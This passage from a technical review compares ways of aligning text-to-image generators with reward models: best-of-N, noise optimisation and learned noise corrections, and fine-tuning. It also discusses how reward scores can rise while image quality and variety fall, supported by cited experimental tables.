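$$\frac{1}{Z}\int_{G(z)\in A} p_0(z)\,e^{r(G(z))/\beta}\,dz \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\int_{A}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}\,dx \;=\; \pi^*(A).$$

The two integrals are equal because all the noise arrays that produce a given image have the same reward. The formula therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the image's probability is also multiplied by that factor.

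In the earlier example, a red car earned a reward of 1 and any other colour earned 0. Reweighting the images with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the share of red cars from 20% to about 65%. Reweighting the noise gives the same share, because the noise arrays that lead to a red car gain the same extra weight. If no array leads to a red car, the share stays at zero for any $\beta$.

Ideal fine-tuning has the same limit, but real fine-tuning only approximates the ideal. Changing the weights can let the generator make images that it couldn't make from any noise before, which a noise method can't do.

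Rare successes are also hard to find in practice. If one array in a thousand gives a red car, $\beta = 0.1$ would in theory raise the share of red cars to 96%. But someone drawing arrays at random would need to generate a thousand images on average to find the first one. Nobody can sample from $q^*$ directly, because finding the weight of an array requires running the generator and the reward model. Practical methods have to search for good noise or learn to predict it, and they fall short of the ideal result.

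### Best-of-N

The simplest search generates $N$ images from different starting noises and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each image has probability $p$ of success and the reward always ranks successes above failures, the chance of keeping a successful image is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.2$, that is 36% for two images, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

When the reward is always 0 or 1, best-of-$N$ produces exactly the distribution $q^*$ for some value of $\beta$. For best-of-five, that value is about 0.475. With graded rewards the match is only approximate, but $N$ still plays the role of $\beta$, and a larger $N$ gives the reward more influence over what the user sees.

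Generating more images to choose from brings quickly diminishing returns. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the highest reward among four images is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.25 with 50 images and 3.24 with 1,000. Going from 50 images to 1,000 therefore takes 20 times as much computation but adds only 0.99 standard deviations, slightly less than going from one image to four.

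Best-of-N works with any generator and any reward, including a person's choice. It doesn't require starting noise, so Tong and colleagues could use it on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model. It always selects from images the generator produces by ordinary sampling, but a large $N$ makes it more likely that the selected image is one the reward model scores too highly.

### Optimising the noise for each image

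ReNO starts with one random array and improves it. It generates an image, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise, moves the noise in that direction and repeats, by default for 50 images in all. The aim is to find

$$\max_z\; r(G(z)) - \mathrm{Reg}(z),$$

where the second term keeps $z$ similar to ordinary Gaussian noise, the only kind that the generator has learned to handle. The gradient has to pass back through the generator, so ReNO uses distilled generators, which imitate a slower generator in one to four steps.

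ZeNO, a 2026 method, estimates the direction from scores alone. It adds small random changes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_K$ to the noise, scaled by $\sigma$, and scores the resulting images. With $R_i$ for the scores and $\bar R$ for their average, the estimated gradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{(K-1)\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)\,\epsilon_i.$$

With two changes, $\sigma = 0.1$ and scores of 0.6 and 0.4, this equals $\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$, which points from the worse change to the better one. McAllister and colleagues' finite difference update uses the same idea to train the generator's weights. ZeNO works with rewards that have no gradient, such as a count of detected objects, but it needs many images for each step.

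Both methods aim for something different from the ideal, $q^*$. In the example, $q^*$ still gives a car of another colour 35% of the time, in proportion to how often the generator made such images before. An optimiser adjusts every array to raise its score, so it doesn't preserve those proportions. It also has to start again for each new image.

### Training a network to correct any noise

Noise Hypernetworks, or HyperNoise, moves this work into training. A network $f$ receives the random noise and the prompt and predicts a correction, and the frozen generator starts from the corrected noise $z + f(z)$. Training minimises

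$$\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2 - r\big(G(z+f(z))\big),$$

averaged over noise and prompts. The network is a copy of the generator with a low-rank adapter, and it starts with a correction of zero, so training begins from normal images.

The first term limits how far the corrected noise can move from the Gaussian distribution. It approximates the KL divergence between the two, which is at least as large as the KL divergence between the new and original image distributions. Limiting the change in the noise should therefore limit the change in the images. This is useful because the KL divergence between the outputs of two distilled generators is hard to compute.

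However, the guarantee is loose. The error in the approximation is at most $d(-\log(1-L)-L)$, where $d$ is the number of values in the noise and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the correction changes as the noise changes. $L$ must be below 1. For the 16,384 values behind a typical 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image and $L = 0.1$, the bound is about 88. Eyring and colleagues don't enforce a limit on $L$ during training, but rely on starting the corrections at zero and on the penalty to keep them small.

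They trained the network on about 70,000 prompts with ReNO's reward, a weighted combination of ImageReward, HPS v2.1, PickScore and a CLIP score. GenEval played no part in training. The table gives GenEval scores, with the time per image in brackets:

| Method | SD-Turbo | SANA-Sprint | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.68 (0.7 s) |
| HyperNoise | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) |
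| Repeated prompt rewriting | 0.59 (95 s) | 0.75 (95 s) | – |
| Best-of-50 | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | – |
| ReNO | 0.63 (20 s) | 0.81 (30 s) | 0.76 (40 s) |

On each generator, HyperNoise gives roughly half of ReNO's improvement while adding at most 0.2 seconds per image. ReNO beats best-of-50 with the same number of images but takes twice as long. Best-of-100 would have been a fairer comparison and would probably have come a little closer to ReNO.

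Rewriting the prompt and changing the starting noise helped with different skills. On SANA-Sprint, repeated rewriting with a small Llama model raised the counting score from 0.64 to 0.82 but lowered the position score from 0.41 to 0.36. HyperNoise, which changes the noise, raised counting to 0.71 and position to 0.51. RePrompt and other rewriters have improved position considerably, so the drop may be specific to this rewriter.

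### Correcting the noise against fine-tuning the generator

Eyring and colleagues also used the same reward to fine-tune SANA-Sprint itself. They passed the reward's gradient back into a low-rank adapter in the generator, which is reward backpropagation. Both methods trained on one-step generation, and the comparison then tested them with one, two and four steps:

| Generator steps | Original | Fine-tuned | HyperNoise |
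|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Correcting the noise raised the GenEval score, whereas fine-tuning the generator lowered it. The extra run of the correction network doesn't explain the gap, because HyperNoise with one generator step beat the original generator with four steps. Smaller adapters didn't solve the problem with fine-tuning, whose best one-step score was 0.68. The fine-tuned generator's images contained the kind of artefacts that raise a reward without improving the picture.

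A simpler experiment rewarded redness, measured as the red channel minus the average of the green and blue channels. Fine-tuning made images redder, but they soon became less recognisable and their ImageReward scores fell. HyperNoise also made images redder, with little loss in ImageReward, because the frozen generator still turned the noise into a picture.

These results are the most direct evidence that a noise method can beat fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning baseline was weak because it lacked HyperNoise's penalty for moving away from the original distribution. Flow-GRPO also damaged images when Liu and colleagues used it to train for composition without a KL penalty. The learning rate may also have hurt the baseline. In the redness experiment, Eyring and colleagues gave fine-tuning a tenth of HyperNoise's learning rate to prevent a collapse into pure red images. In the main experiment,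 they used the same, higher rate for both methods.

A fine-tuned generator that scores below the original would also have scored higher if its training had stopped earlier. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, on a distilled generator, correcting the noise is much safer than unregularised reward backpropagation. It did not test a version trained with DPO or with reinforcement learning such as GRPO.

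### Learning corrections from scores alone

HyperNoise needs a differentiable reward. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) introduces LeNO, which trains a similar network with GRPO and needs only a score for each image.

For a starting noise $z$, the network predicts an average correction $\mu(z,y)$, and LeNO adds some randomness to it:

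$$a = \eta\,\mu(z,y) + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad z' = \|z\|\,\frac{z+a}{\|z+a\|}.$$

The second formula adds the correction and then restores the noise to its original length. During training, LeNO tries 32 random corrections for the same prompt and starting noise, scores the resulting images and converts the scores into GRPO advantages. It then makes the better corrections more likely. The corrections come from a Gaussian distribution, so their probabilities are easy to compute. The generator can therefore keep its deterministic sampler, unlike in Flow-GRPO.

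Restoring the length also gives a simple KL penalty. If the average correction is zero, adding random changes and restoring the length leaves the noise exactly Gaussian. The KL divergence from Gaussian noise is therefore at most $\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}$ times the average squared length of $\mu$, however fast the correction changes. In one test with ImageReward as the training reward, a penalty weight of 0.01 increased the gain from 0.19 without a penalty to 0.25, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.01.

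Kim and colleagues tested LeNO on SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, training a separate network for each reward. Each score below comes from the reward that guided the training or search:

| Method | Network evaluations per image | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.761 | 21.93 |
| HyperNoise | 2 | 0.939 | 21.95 |
| LeNO | 2 | 1.019 | 22.72 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 1.201 | 22.99 |
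| ZeNO | 800 | 1.260 | 23.04 |
| ψ-Sampler | 800 | 1.421 | 23.18 |
| LeNO, then best-of-50 | 100 | 1.444 | 23.19 |

Correcting the noise once with LeNO gives 59% of the ImageReward gain from best-of-800. Generating 50 images from corrected noise and keeping the best gives a higher score than any of the 800-evaluation searches, including ψ-Sampler, which uses the reward's gradient. Raising the average score before selecting evidently takes much less computation than selecting from very many images made from uncorrected noise. ZeNO is only slightly better than best-of-800 on the same budget.

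To check whether LeNO had only learned to exploit one reward model, Kim and colleagues also scored each trained version on the other rewards. Training on PickScore raised ImageReward by 0.16, and training on ImageReward raised PickScore by 0.05. The other combinations improved too. But these reward models were trained on similar human choices, and no people judged the images.

LeNO's advantage over HyperNoise is less certain than it appears from the table. HyperNoise barely changed PickScore, perhaps because its loss weighs the raw reward against a fixed penalty, which makes it sensitive to the reward's numerical scale. Kim and colleagues changed only the reward and left HyperNoise's other settings at their defaults. GRPO avoids the scale problem by standardising the scores. With the combined reward that HyperNoise was designed for, the two methods were almost equal on SANA-Sprint, where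 HyperNoise raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.71 and LeNO to 0.70.

The same table of GenEval results lists DPO-SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained with Diffusion-DPO, at 0.59, up 0.04 from the original model's 0.55. SANA-Sprint already scored 0.67 before LeNO raised it by 0.03, so its higher final score doesn't show that LeNO works better than DPO. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same generator.

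### Expensive rewards: the protein experiment

Training a correction network makes most sense when each score takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues tested this with one-step generators of protein backbones, the chains that give proteins their shape. They scored each backbone by using one program to design amino-acid sequences for it and another to predict how those sequences would fold. A backbone counts as designable if the closest predicted shape is within 2 ångströms of the intended one. This reward has no usable gradient, so HyperNoise can't use it.

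| Method | Score queries per new backbone | Designable, smaller generator | Designable, larger generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 29% |
| ZeNO | 480 | 28% | 40% |
| LeNO | 0 | 31% | 42% |

LeNO did slightly better than ZeNO on this measure without scoring any new backbones. But on the larger generator, ZeNO had the smaller average error, 2.60 ångströms compared with 2.95 for LeNO. LeNO also made the backbones slightly more alike.

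Training LeNO took 1,000 rounds of 36 scored backbones each, or about 36,000 queries. ZeNO uses 480 queries per backbone, so LeNO needs fewer total queries after about 75 backbones.

That break-even point depends heavily on which method LeNO is compared with. If each backbone from the smaller generator independently had a 15% chance of being designable, the best of two would be designable 28% of the time and the best of three 39% of the time. A few random draws might therefore match ZeNO's 480 queries. The success rate probably varies with protein length, which would make selection less effective, but Kim and colleagues report no best-of-N result for proteins. Compared with selection from three backbones, LeNO would have to generate about 12,000 new backbones to make up for its training. It would still have the advantage of needing no scores after training.

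### Learning a noise distribution for each prompt

Another approach, used by FIND in 2024, is to draw the starting noise from a new distribution that depends on the prompt. FIND's only action is the choice of that noise, whereas DPOK treats every denoising step as an action.

*A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Miao, Poupart and colleagues, 2025) introduces Noise PPO, which trains a network to choose the starting noise for each prompt. The network reads the prompt and predicts the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. The generator makes an image from one draw, and PPO updates the network according to the reward. A KL penalty keeps the distribution close to the standard Gaussian. Training took about 20 hours on one A100 GPU, with 10,000 prompts and a four-step generator distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

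Noise PPO raised the sum of the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPS v2 only slightly, from 55.29 to 55.58, even though it was trained on these rewards. The same comparison lists Diffusion-DPO at 51.36 and DDPO at 50.72, but those results come from another study and start from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 51.16. Noise PPO started from the distilled generator, which already scored almost four points higher than Diffusion-DPO.

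LeNO's experiments suggest that the gains are small because a correction that depends only on the prompt has to suit every random noise array. If one array needs a change of +1 in some direction and another needs −1, the best shared correction is zero. When Kim and colleagues removed the starting noise from LeNO's input, the reward rose a little and then stopped improving, while the full version continued to improve. Noise PPO can also adjust the spread of the noise, but this doesn't let it correct each array differently.

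Changing the starting noise may help less when the generator takes more sampling steps. Miao and colleagues found that Noise PPO's advantage mostly shrank as the number of steps grew, which they attribute to repeated denoising weakening the influence of the starting noise. HyperNoise's GenEval gain on SANA-Sprint also fell, from 0.05 at one step to 0.01 at 32, although SANA-Sprint isn't designed for so many steps.

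The starting noise can still matter when generation takes many steps. In *NoiseAR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that divides the noise into square patches and predicts a Gaussian distribution for each one from the prompt and the patches before it. They trained it on 100,000 prompts, each paired with a noise array made by running the generator one step forward and then back, which can leave information about the prompt in the noise. Using 50 steps on DrawBench prompts, they reported that NoiseAR raised Stable Diffusion XL's ImageReward score from 52.7 to 76.0 (apparently the usual score multiplied by 100) and added only 0.03 seconds to a 15-second generation.

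Golden Noise, an earlier method, also learns from prepared examples of good noise. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised the same score to 57.5 but slightly lowered the DrawBench scores of two other generators. Noise that works well for one generator may not work well for another. When Kim and colleagues used a version trained for Stable Diffusion XL with SDXL-Turbo, ImageReward rose only from 0.761 to 0.762.

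NoiseAR can also learn from preference pairs. Because it gives every noise array an exact probability, DPO can train it without the denoising-error estimate that Diffusion-DPO uses. Li and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 2,000 prompts and scored them with a combination of ImageReward, PickScore and a third preference model. For each prompt, they kept the best and worst images only when their scores were far apart, which left 348 pairs.

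| Generator | ImageReward before DPO | After | HPS v2 before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.00 | 76.20 | 27.86 | 27.87 |
| DreamShaper | 107.91 | 112.58 | 31.02 | 31.24 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 92.51 | 93.27 | 29.51 | 29.42 |

Li and colleagues used ImageReward to help choose the pairs, so the gains in ImageReward score are less convincing than the HPS v2 results, which barely changed on two of the three generators. On Stable Diffusion XL, nearly all of the improvement had already come from the prepared noise examples. They present the DPO run as a proof of concept, and it used too few pairs to show how much preference training could add to a noise model.

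## Inflated reward scores and loss of variety

Most of the evidence for noise correction is higher scores from reward models such as ImageReward and PickScore, as is much of the evidence for reinforcement learning and preference pairs. Higher scores can overstate how much people would like the new images, which may even be worse than the old ones.

### How a score can rise while images get worse

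One can write a reward score as $r = q + e$, where $q$ is how much people would like the image and $e$ is the reward model's error. Training raises $r$, and an increase in $e$ counts as much as an equal increase in $q$. If training lowers $q$ by 0.1 and raises $e$ by 0.5, the reward rises by 0.4 even though people would like the images less. A second reward model that shares 60% of the error would also score the images higher, by 0.2. Only a judge that shares less than 20% of the error would score them lower.

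In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using a different reward each time, and tested the resulting models on several benchmarks. One was their own UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each requirement.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
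| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPS v2 made the images oversaturated and less accurate on all three benchmarks. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor still gave them higher scores than the original generator's images, although none of these was used in training. Testing with a different reward model is therefore not enough if it gives high scores to similar features.

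In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models against human labels. They collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but one had a visible fault, such as a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket. HPS v2 gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward reached 68%, counting ties as half, and the aesthetic predictor reached 42%.

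Yet HPS v2 had easily beaten ImageReward on its own test set. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well it detects broken objects. DeQA, the quality measure in the Flow-GRPO experiments, scored the clean image higher in 51% of pairs, which is close to chance. Its stable scores under a KL penalty are therefore weak evidence that the generator still drew limbs and objects correctly.

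### Near-tied rewards and Pref-GRPO

GRPO can make this problem worse when a reward model gives several images almost the same score. Because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The four images may be equally good, and the last may have scored highest only because its colours are slightly stronger, but training still pushes the generator towards it as strongly as if it were clearly better.

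Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. In their experiments, HPS v2 gave more tightly clustered scores than UnifiedReward, and training on it failed sooner, with image quality beginning to collapse around step 160 while the reward kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward gradually made the images unnaturally dark.

In Pref-GRPO, a vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

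$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}(x_i \succ x_j).$$

Four images in a consistent order receive win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO divides these win rates by their standard deviation, as it does with scores, so the advantages are the same as for the near-tied scores. The wider spread of the win rates therefore can't be what helps, although Wang and colleagues give it as one reason for the method's success.

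Win rates limit the effect of one extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equally scored images has an advantage of 2.65, while the best image in a consistent ranking by win rate has an advantage of only 1.53. The judge also sees both images before choosing, which may make its decisions on similar images more reliable.

Wang and colleagues tested ranking without the new pairwise judge by converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method, which uses both, reached 69.5. Ranking seems to make training more stable, but nearly 90% of the benchmark gain over ordinary UnifiedReward training came from the new judge.

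Pref-GRPO still scored 67.9 when the researchers reversed 10% of its comparisons at random. This suggests that it can tolerate occasional random mistakes, but the test doesn't show whether it resists reward hacking, which depends on errors that consistently favour the same kind of image. The additional comparisons increased the time spent on rewards per training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

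No humans rated the tuned generators' images, but five annotators checked Gemini's judgments on 400 individual requirements. Gemini's judgments matched the majority's 83% of the time. This supports the result on accuracy but gives little evidence of which images people would prefer.

### What the KL penalty does to variety

The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the images that the tuned generator makes, so it penalizes making images that the original generator would almost never make much more than it penalizes no longer making a common kind of image.

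Suppose the original generator sets half of its street scenes at night and the tuned one sets only 1% at night. The reverse KL is 0.64, and the forward KL, which averages over the original generator's images, is 1.61. If the tuned generator stops producing night scenes entirely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

Even the ideal solution under the reverse KL keeps this balance only if day and night scenes receive exactly equal rewards. If day scenes score 0.05 higher and $\beta = 0.01$, they become about 148 times as common as night scenes, so a small bias in the reward can remove nearly all of the variety.

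The penalty usually compares the two generators' velocities during sampling. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that this can penalise a change in the sampling path even if the finished images have the same distribution. They keep the velocity penalty for stability and add a term based on the finished images.

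One version lowers an image's reward according to its average similarity to the others in its group, measured by DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. If three images are identical and the fourth has nothing in common with them, their average similarities to the rest are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, so the fourth gains an advantage. Another version uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of samples, to keep the new images close to the original generator's.

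On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the second version reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with 9% more variety than training with the velocity penalty alone, and took 7% longer. The DreamSim version reached 0.96 on text rendering with 17% more variety and took 1% longer. The 9% gain is more convincing because that version did not train on a measure of variety. Passaro and colleagues compared generators at the same reward level, so a method could not look more varied simply because it learned less.

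A stronger KL penalty does not always improve results. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports good images from Stable Diffusion XL with a penalty weight of 10, but the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and worked best at 0.1. Testing each weight took 32 H100 GPU-hours. In *GARDO* (2025), a KL penalty reduced reward hacking in DiffusionNFT, but the GenEval score reached only 0.72 after the same 400 training steps. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive penalty kept DiffusionNFT's rewards high and produced fewer plain white backgrounds.

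### Other divergences

Researchers have also tried replacing the reverse KL with other divergences, such as the forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. All of these are f-divergences, a family in which a function $f$ of the probability ratio $t = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ determines the penalty.

Sun, Xia and colleagues, in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, show that the choice changes one part of the DPO loss. The loss compares $\beta f'(t)$ for the winner and loser. For the reverse KL, $f'(t)$ is $\log t + 1$, which gives ordinary DPO because the constant cancels. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

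$$f'(t) = \log\frac{2t}{1+t}.$$

This never exceeds $\log 2$, so making an already favoured winner much more likely gains little. Suppose the winner is twice as likely as it was under the original generator, and the loser half as likely. Ordinary DPO pushes equally hard on their log-probabilities, while the Jensen-Shannon version pushes twice as hard on the loser as on the winner. That could encourage the generator to get worse at producing both images, though Sun and colleagues argue that the smoother loss makes training more stable.

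Seven versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were trained with SPO, each using a different divergence, and tested on 400 prompts. The Jensen-Shannon version scored slightly higher than the others on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2. Its average ImageReward score was 0.631, against 0.619 for the reverse KL version, a gap smaller than the standard error of each average (about 0.047).

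The effect on variety was no clearer. CLIP similarity between images, which is higher when they vary less, rose from 0.799 before training to between 0.839 and 0.847 with the seven divergences. Jensen-Shannon had the highest figure, and the reverse KL reached 0.846. Pixel differences between images also increased, so the images may have gained varied details while their subjects became more alike. These results mostly suggest that the choice of divergence makes little difference, although Sun and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon as the best compromise.

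In *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared the reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences as penalties in GRPO. They trained two autoregressive image models, Janus-7B and LlamaGen, with HPS v2.1 as the reward. The penalty changes each image token's advantage from $A$ to $A - \eta f'(t)$, where $\eta$ sets the penalty's strength.

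Jensen-Shannon had the best score in most of the study's tests, but HPS v2.1 was also one of the test scores, and on Janus-7B its results for the three divergences never differed by more than 0.0011. Jensen-Shannon never gave the least similar images, as judged by CLIP. The reverse KL did in three of the six combinations of generator and benchmark, and the forward KL did in the other three. The study has no results for the untuned generators, so it can't show how much variety the training removed.

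The small differences may not come from the divergences themselves. When the tuned and original probabilities are equal, $f'$ is 1 for the reverse KL, −1 for the forward KL and 0 for Jensen-Shannon. Chiang and colleagues count the zero as an advantage of Jensen-Shannon, but adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ changes this value without changing the divergence. A fairer comparison would set all three values to zero.

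### How exposed each family is

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model to score new images throughout training, so the generator can find an error in the reward model and keep exploiting it. *PRDP* (2024) reports an extreme case in which the prompts were 45 animal names and the reward came from an aesthetic predictor that takes only the image as input. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, learned to make similar images for every animal, while PRDP, which has one, kept the animals distinct. The two methods also differ in other ways.

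More detailed rewards don't remove the problem. Hong and colleagues trained the smaller Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards. HPS v2 improved aesthetics but reduced accuracy, while an object detector improved accuracy but made the images less attractive. Combining rewards helped only partly, and distorted objects appeared with every reward. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPS v3 added a person when the prompt described only a chef's hat behind a snowball, and the image still scored highly.

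Other results are more favourable. On the WISE benchmark, Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS v2 raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding a penalty for visible faults raised it to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Some unwanted changes are also not reward hacking. For example, the cartoon style in McAllister and colleagues' long Flow-GRPO runs had nothing to do with the reward.

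Offline DPO can't seek out new errors in a reward model during training, but it learns whatever biases its pairs contain. It can also do damage of its own. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preference pairs for text rendering:

| Training | Text rendering | GenEval | HPS v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
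| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| Flow-DPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| ThermoDPO, their method | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

Flow-DPO improved the text but damaged the rest of the image. Training on the winning images alone improved all three scores, so biased pairs can't be the main cause. The push away from the losing images is a more likely cause, and ThermoDPO counters it by anchoring training to the winning ones. The table uses a guidance strength of 4.5. At a strength of 2, Flow-DPO raised text rendering from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPS v3 from 5.38 to 7.18, while GenEval fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. The damage therefore depends partly on guidance strength.

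Han and colleagues explain the damage by noting that ideal DPO only changes how often the original generator's images appear, while real training can produce images unlike any of them. In a small experiment, the original generator had learned to place points on a curved surface. Flow-DPO with a weak constraint moved 92% of the points into the preferred regions but left none of them on the surface.

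A fixed generator can make only what its weights allow, which should limit this kind of damage. Best-of-$N$ selection can make an image at most $N$ times as common, because the image must be among the $N$ draws to be chosen. Best-of-four can therefore make an overrated image at most four times as common, compared with about 20 times in the earlier example of ideal fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.1$.

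Noise optimisation has no such limit, and very unusual noise may produce poor images. Eyring and colleagues' redness experiment is still the best measurement of how much protection fixed weights give, although its fine-tuning baseline was unregularised.

Fixed weights give less protection against changes to the request. Promptist and NeuroPrompts lost accuracy while raising aesthetic scores, which is measured reward hacking by input-side methods. No experiment has compared all three families of methods at the same reward, so any ranking of their exposure to reward hacking remains an untested argument.

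### Human raters and a fair test

Reward models and people often agree. Human raters usually preferred the images that PickScore selected from an unchanged generator, and they preferred Diffusion-KTO's and DanceGRPO's tuned generators to the originals. In Han and colleagues' comparison on 30 prompts, raters generally preferred ThermoDPO's images for visual quality. Reward models and people disagree most clearly about the faulty images that Hong and colleagues collected. Agreement probably weakens as training pushes a generator further from ordinary images, but testing this would require human ratings at several points in the same training run.

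A fair test would compare methods at the same training reward, as Passaro and colleagues do, and include the untuned generator. Raters who don't know which method made each image should judge a random sample, scoring overall preference separately from accuracy and visible faults. Generating several images per prompt from different starting noise would show whether variety had fallen. Automatic judges can help if they share neither training data nor a base network with the reward model, and if researchers first check them against human ratings of images from tuned generators.

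Finding such judges is becoming harder as developers use more of them in training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Its developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images to make the score less sensitive to those properties. They combined this reward with checks for missing content and unwanted additions, and with a penalty for known forms of reward hacking. These measures may all improve training, but none of them can then be used as an independent test of the result.

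## When an input-side method is enough

An input-side method can't add new abilities, so whether it can replace reinforcement learning depends on how often the original generator already succeeds. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, measured this for Flow-GRPO and found that it varies greatly between skills.

### How many original images one tuned image is worth

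Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the public version that Liu and colleagues tuned on the GenEval reward. Each generator made 32 images per prompt for GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which appears in the training data. Both started from the same 32 noise arrays and used a deterministic sampler, so any difference between matching images comes from the tuning.

An image counted as correct only if the detector found exactly the requested objects, with the right colours and positions. The official GenEval rule usually accepts extra objects, such as a second bench. On the same images, the original generator scores 0.51 and the tuned one 0.91 under this stricter rule. Under the official rule they score 0.64 and 0.94, close to the published scores.

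The main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ images for a prompt is correct. If $m$ of the 32 images are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{32-m}{k}\Big/\binom{32}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ images that contain no correct image. With 4 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 70%, which is how often someone would succeed by generating eight images and picking one with a judge that never made mistakes.

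The last column below gives the smallest $k$ at which the original generator's pass@k reaches the tuned generator's pass@1:

| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Tuned, pass@1 | Tuned, pass@32 | Original images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
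| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Two objects in two colours | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 128 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

Zhang and Liu call a gain "sharpening" if 32 or fewer images from the original model match one from the tuned model and pass@32 rises by at most 0.02. They call it "unlocking" if 32 images from the original model aren't enough. By these definitions, training sharpened the first four skills and unlocked spatial relations. Attribute binding, which involves two objects in two colours, is mixed because eight original images match one tuned image but pass@32 rises by 0.08.

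The original generator had already solved 347 of the 353 prompts for the four sharpened skills at least once in 32 images. That left only six prompts for training to unlock, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can only sharpen these skills.

The overall figure of 31 images is misleading because no single skill needs about 31. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* plots one best-of-N curve for the same generator over all of GenEval, and says it suggests that a tuned generator can match or beat best-of-N selection while generating only one image. A
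 curve like that can hide the fact that a few images would be enough for several skills.

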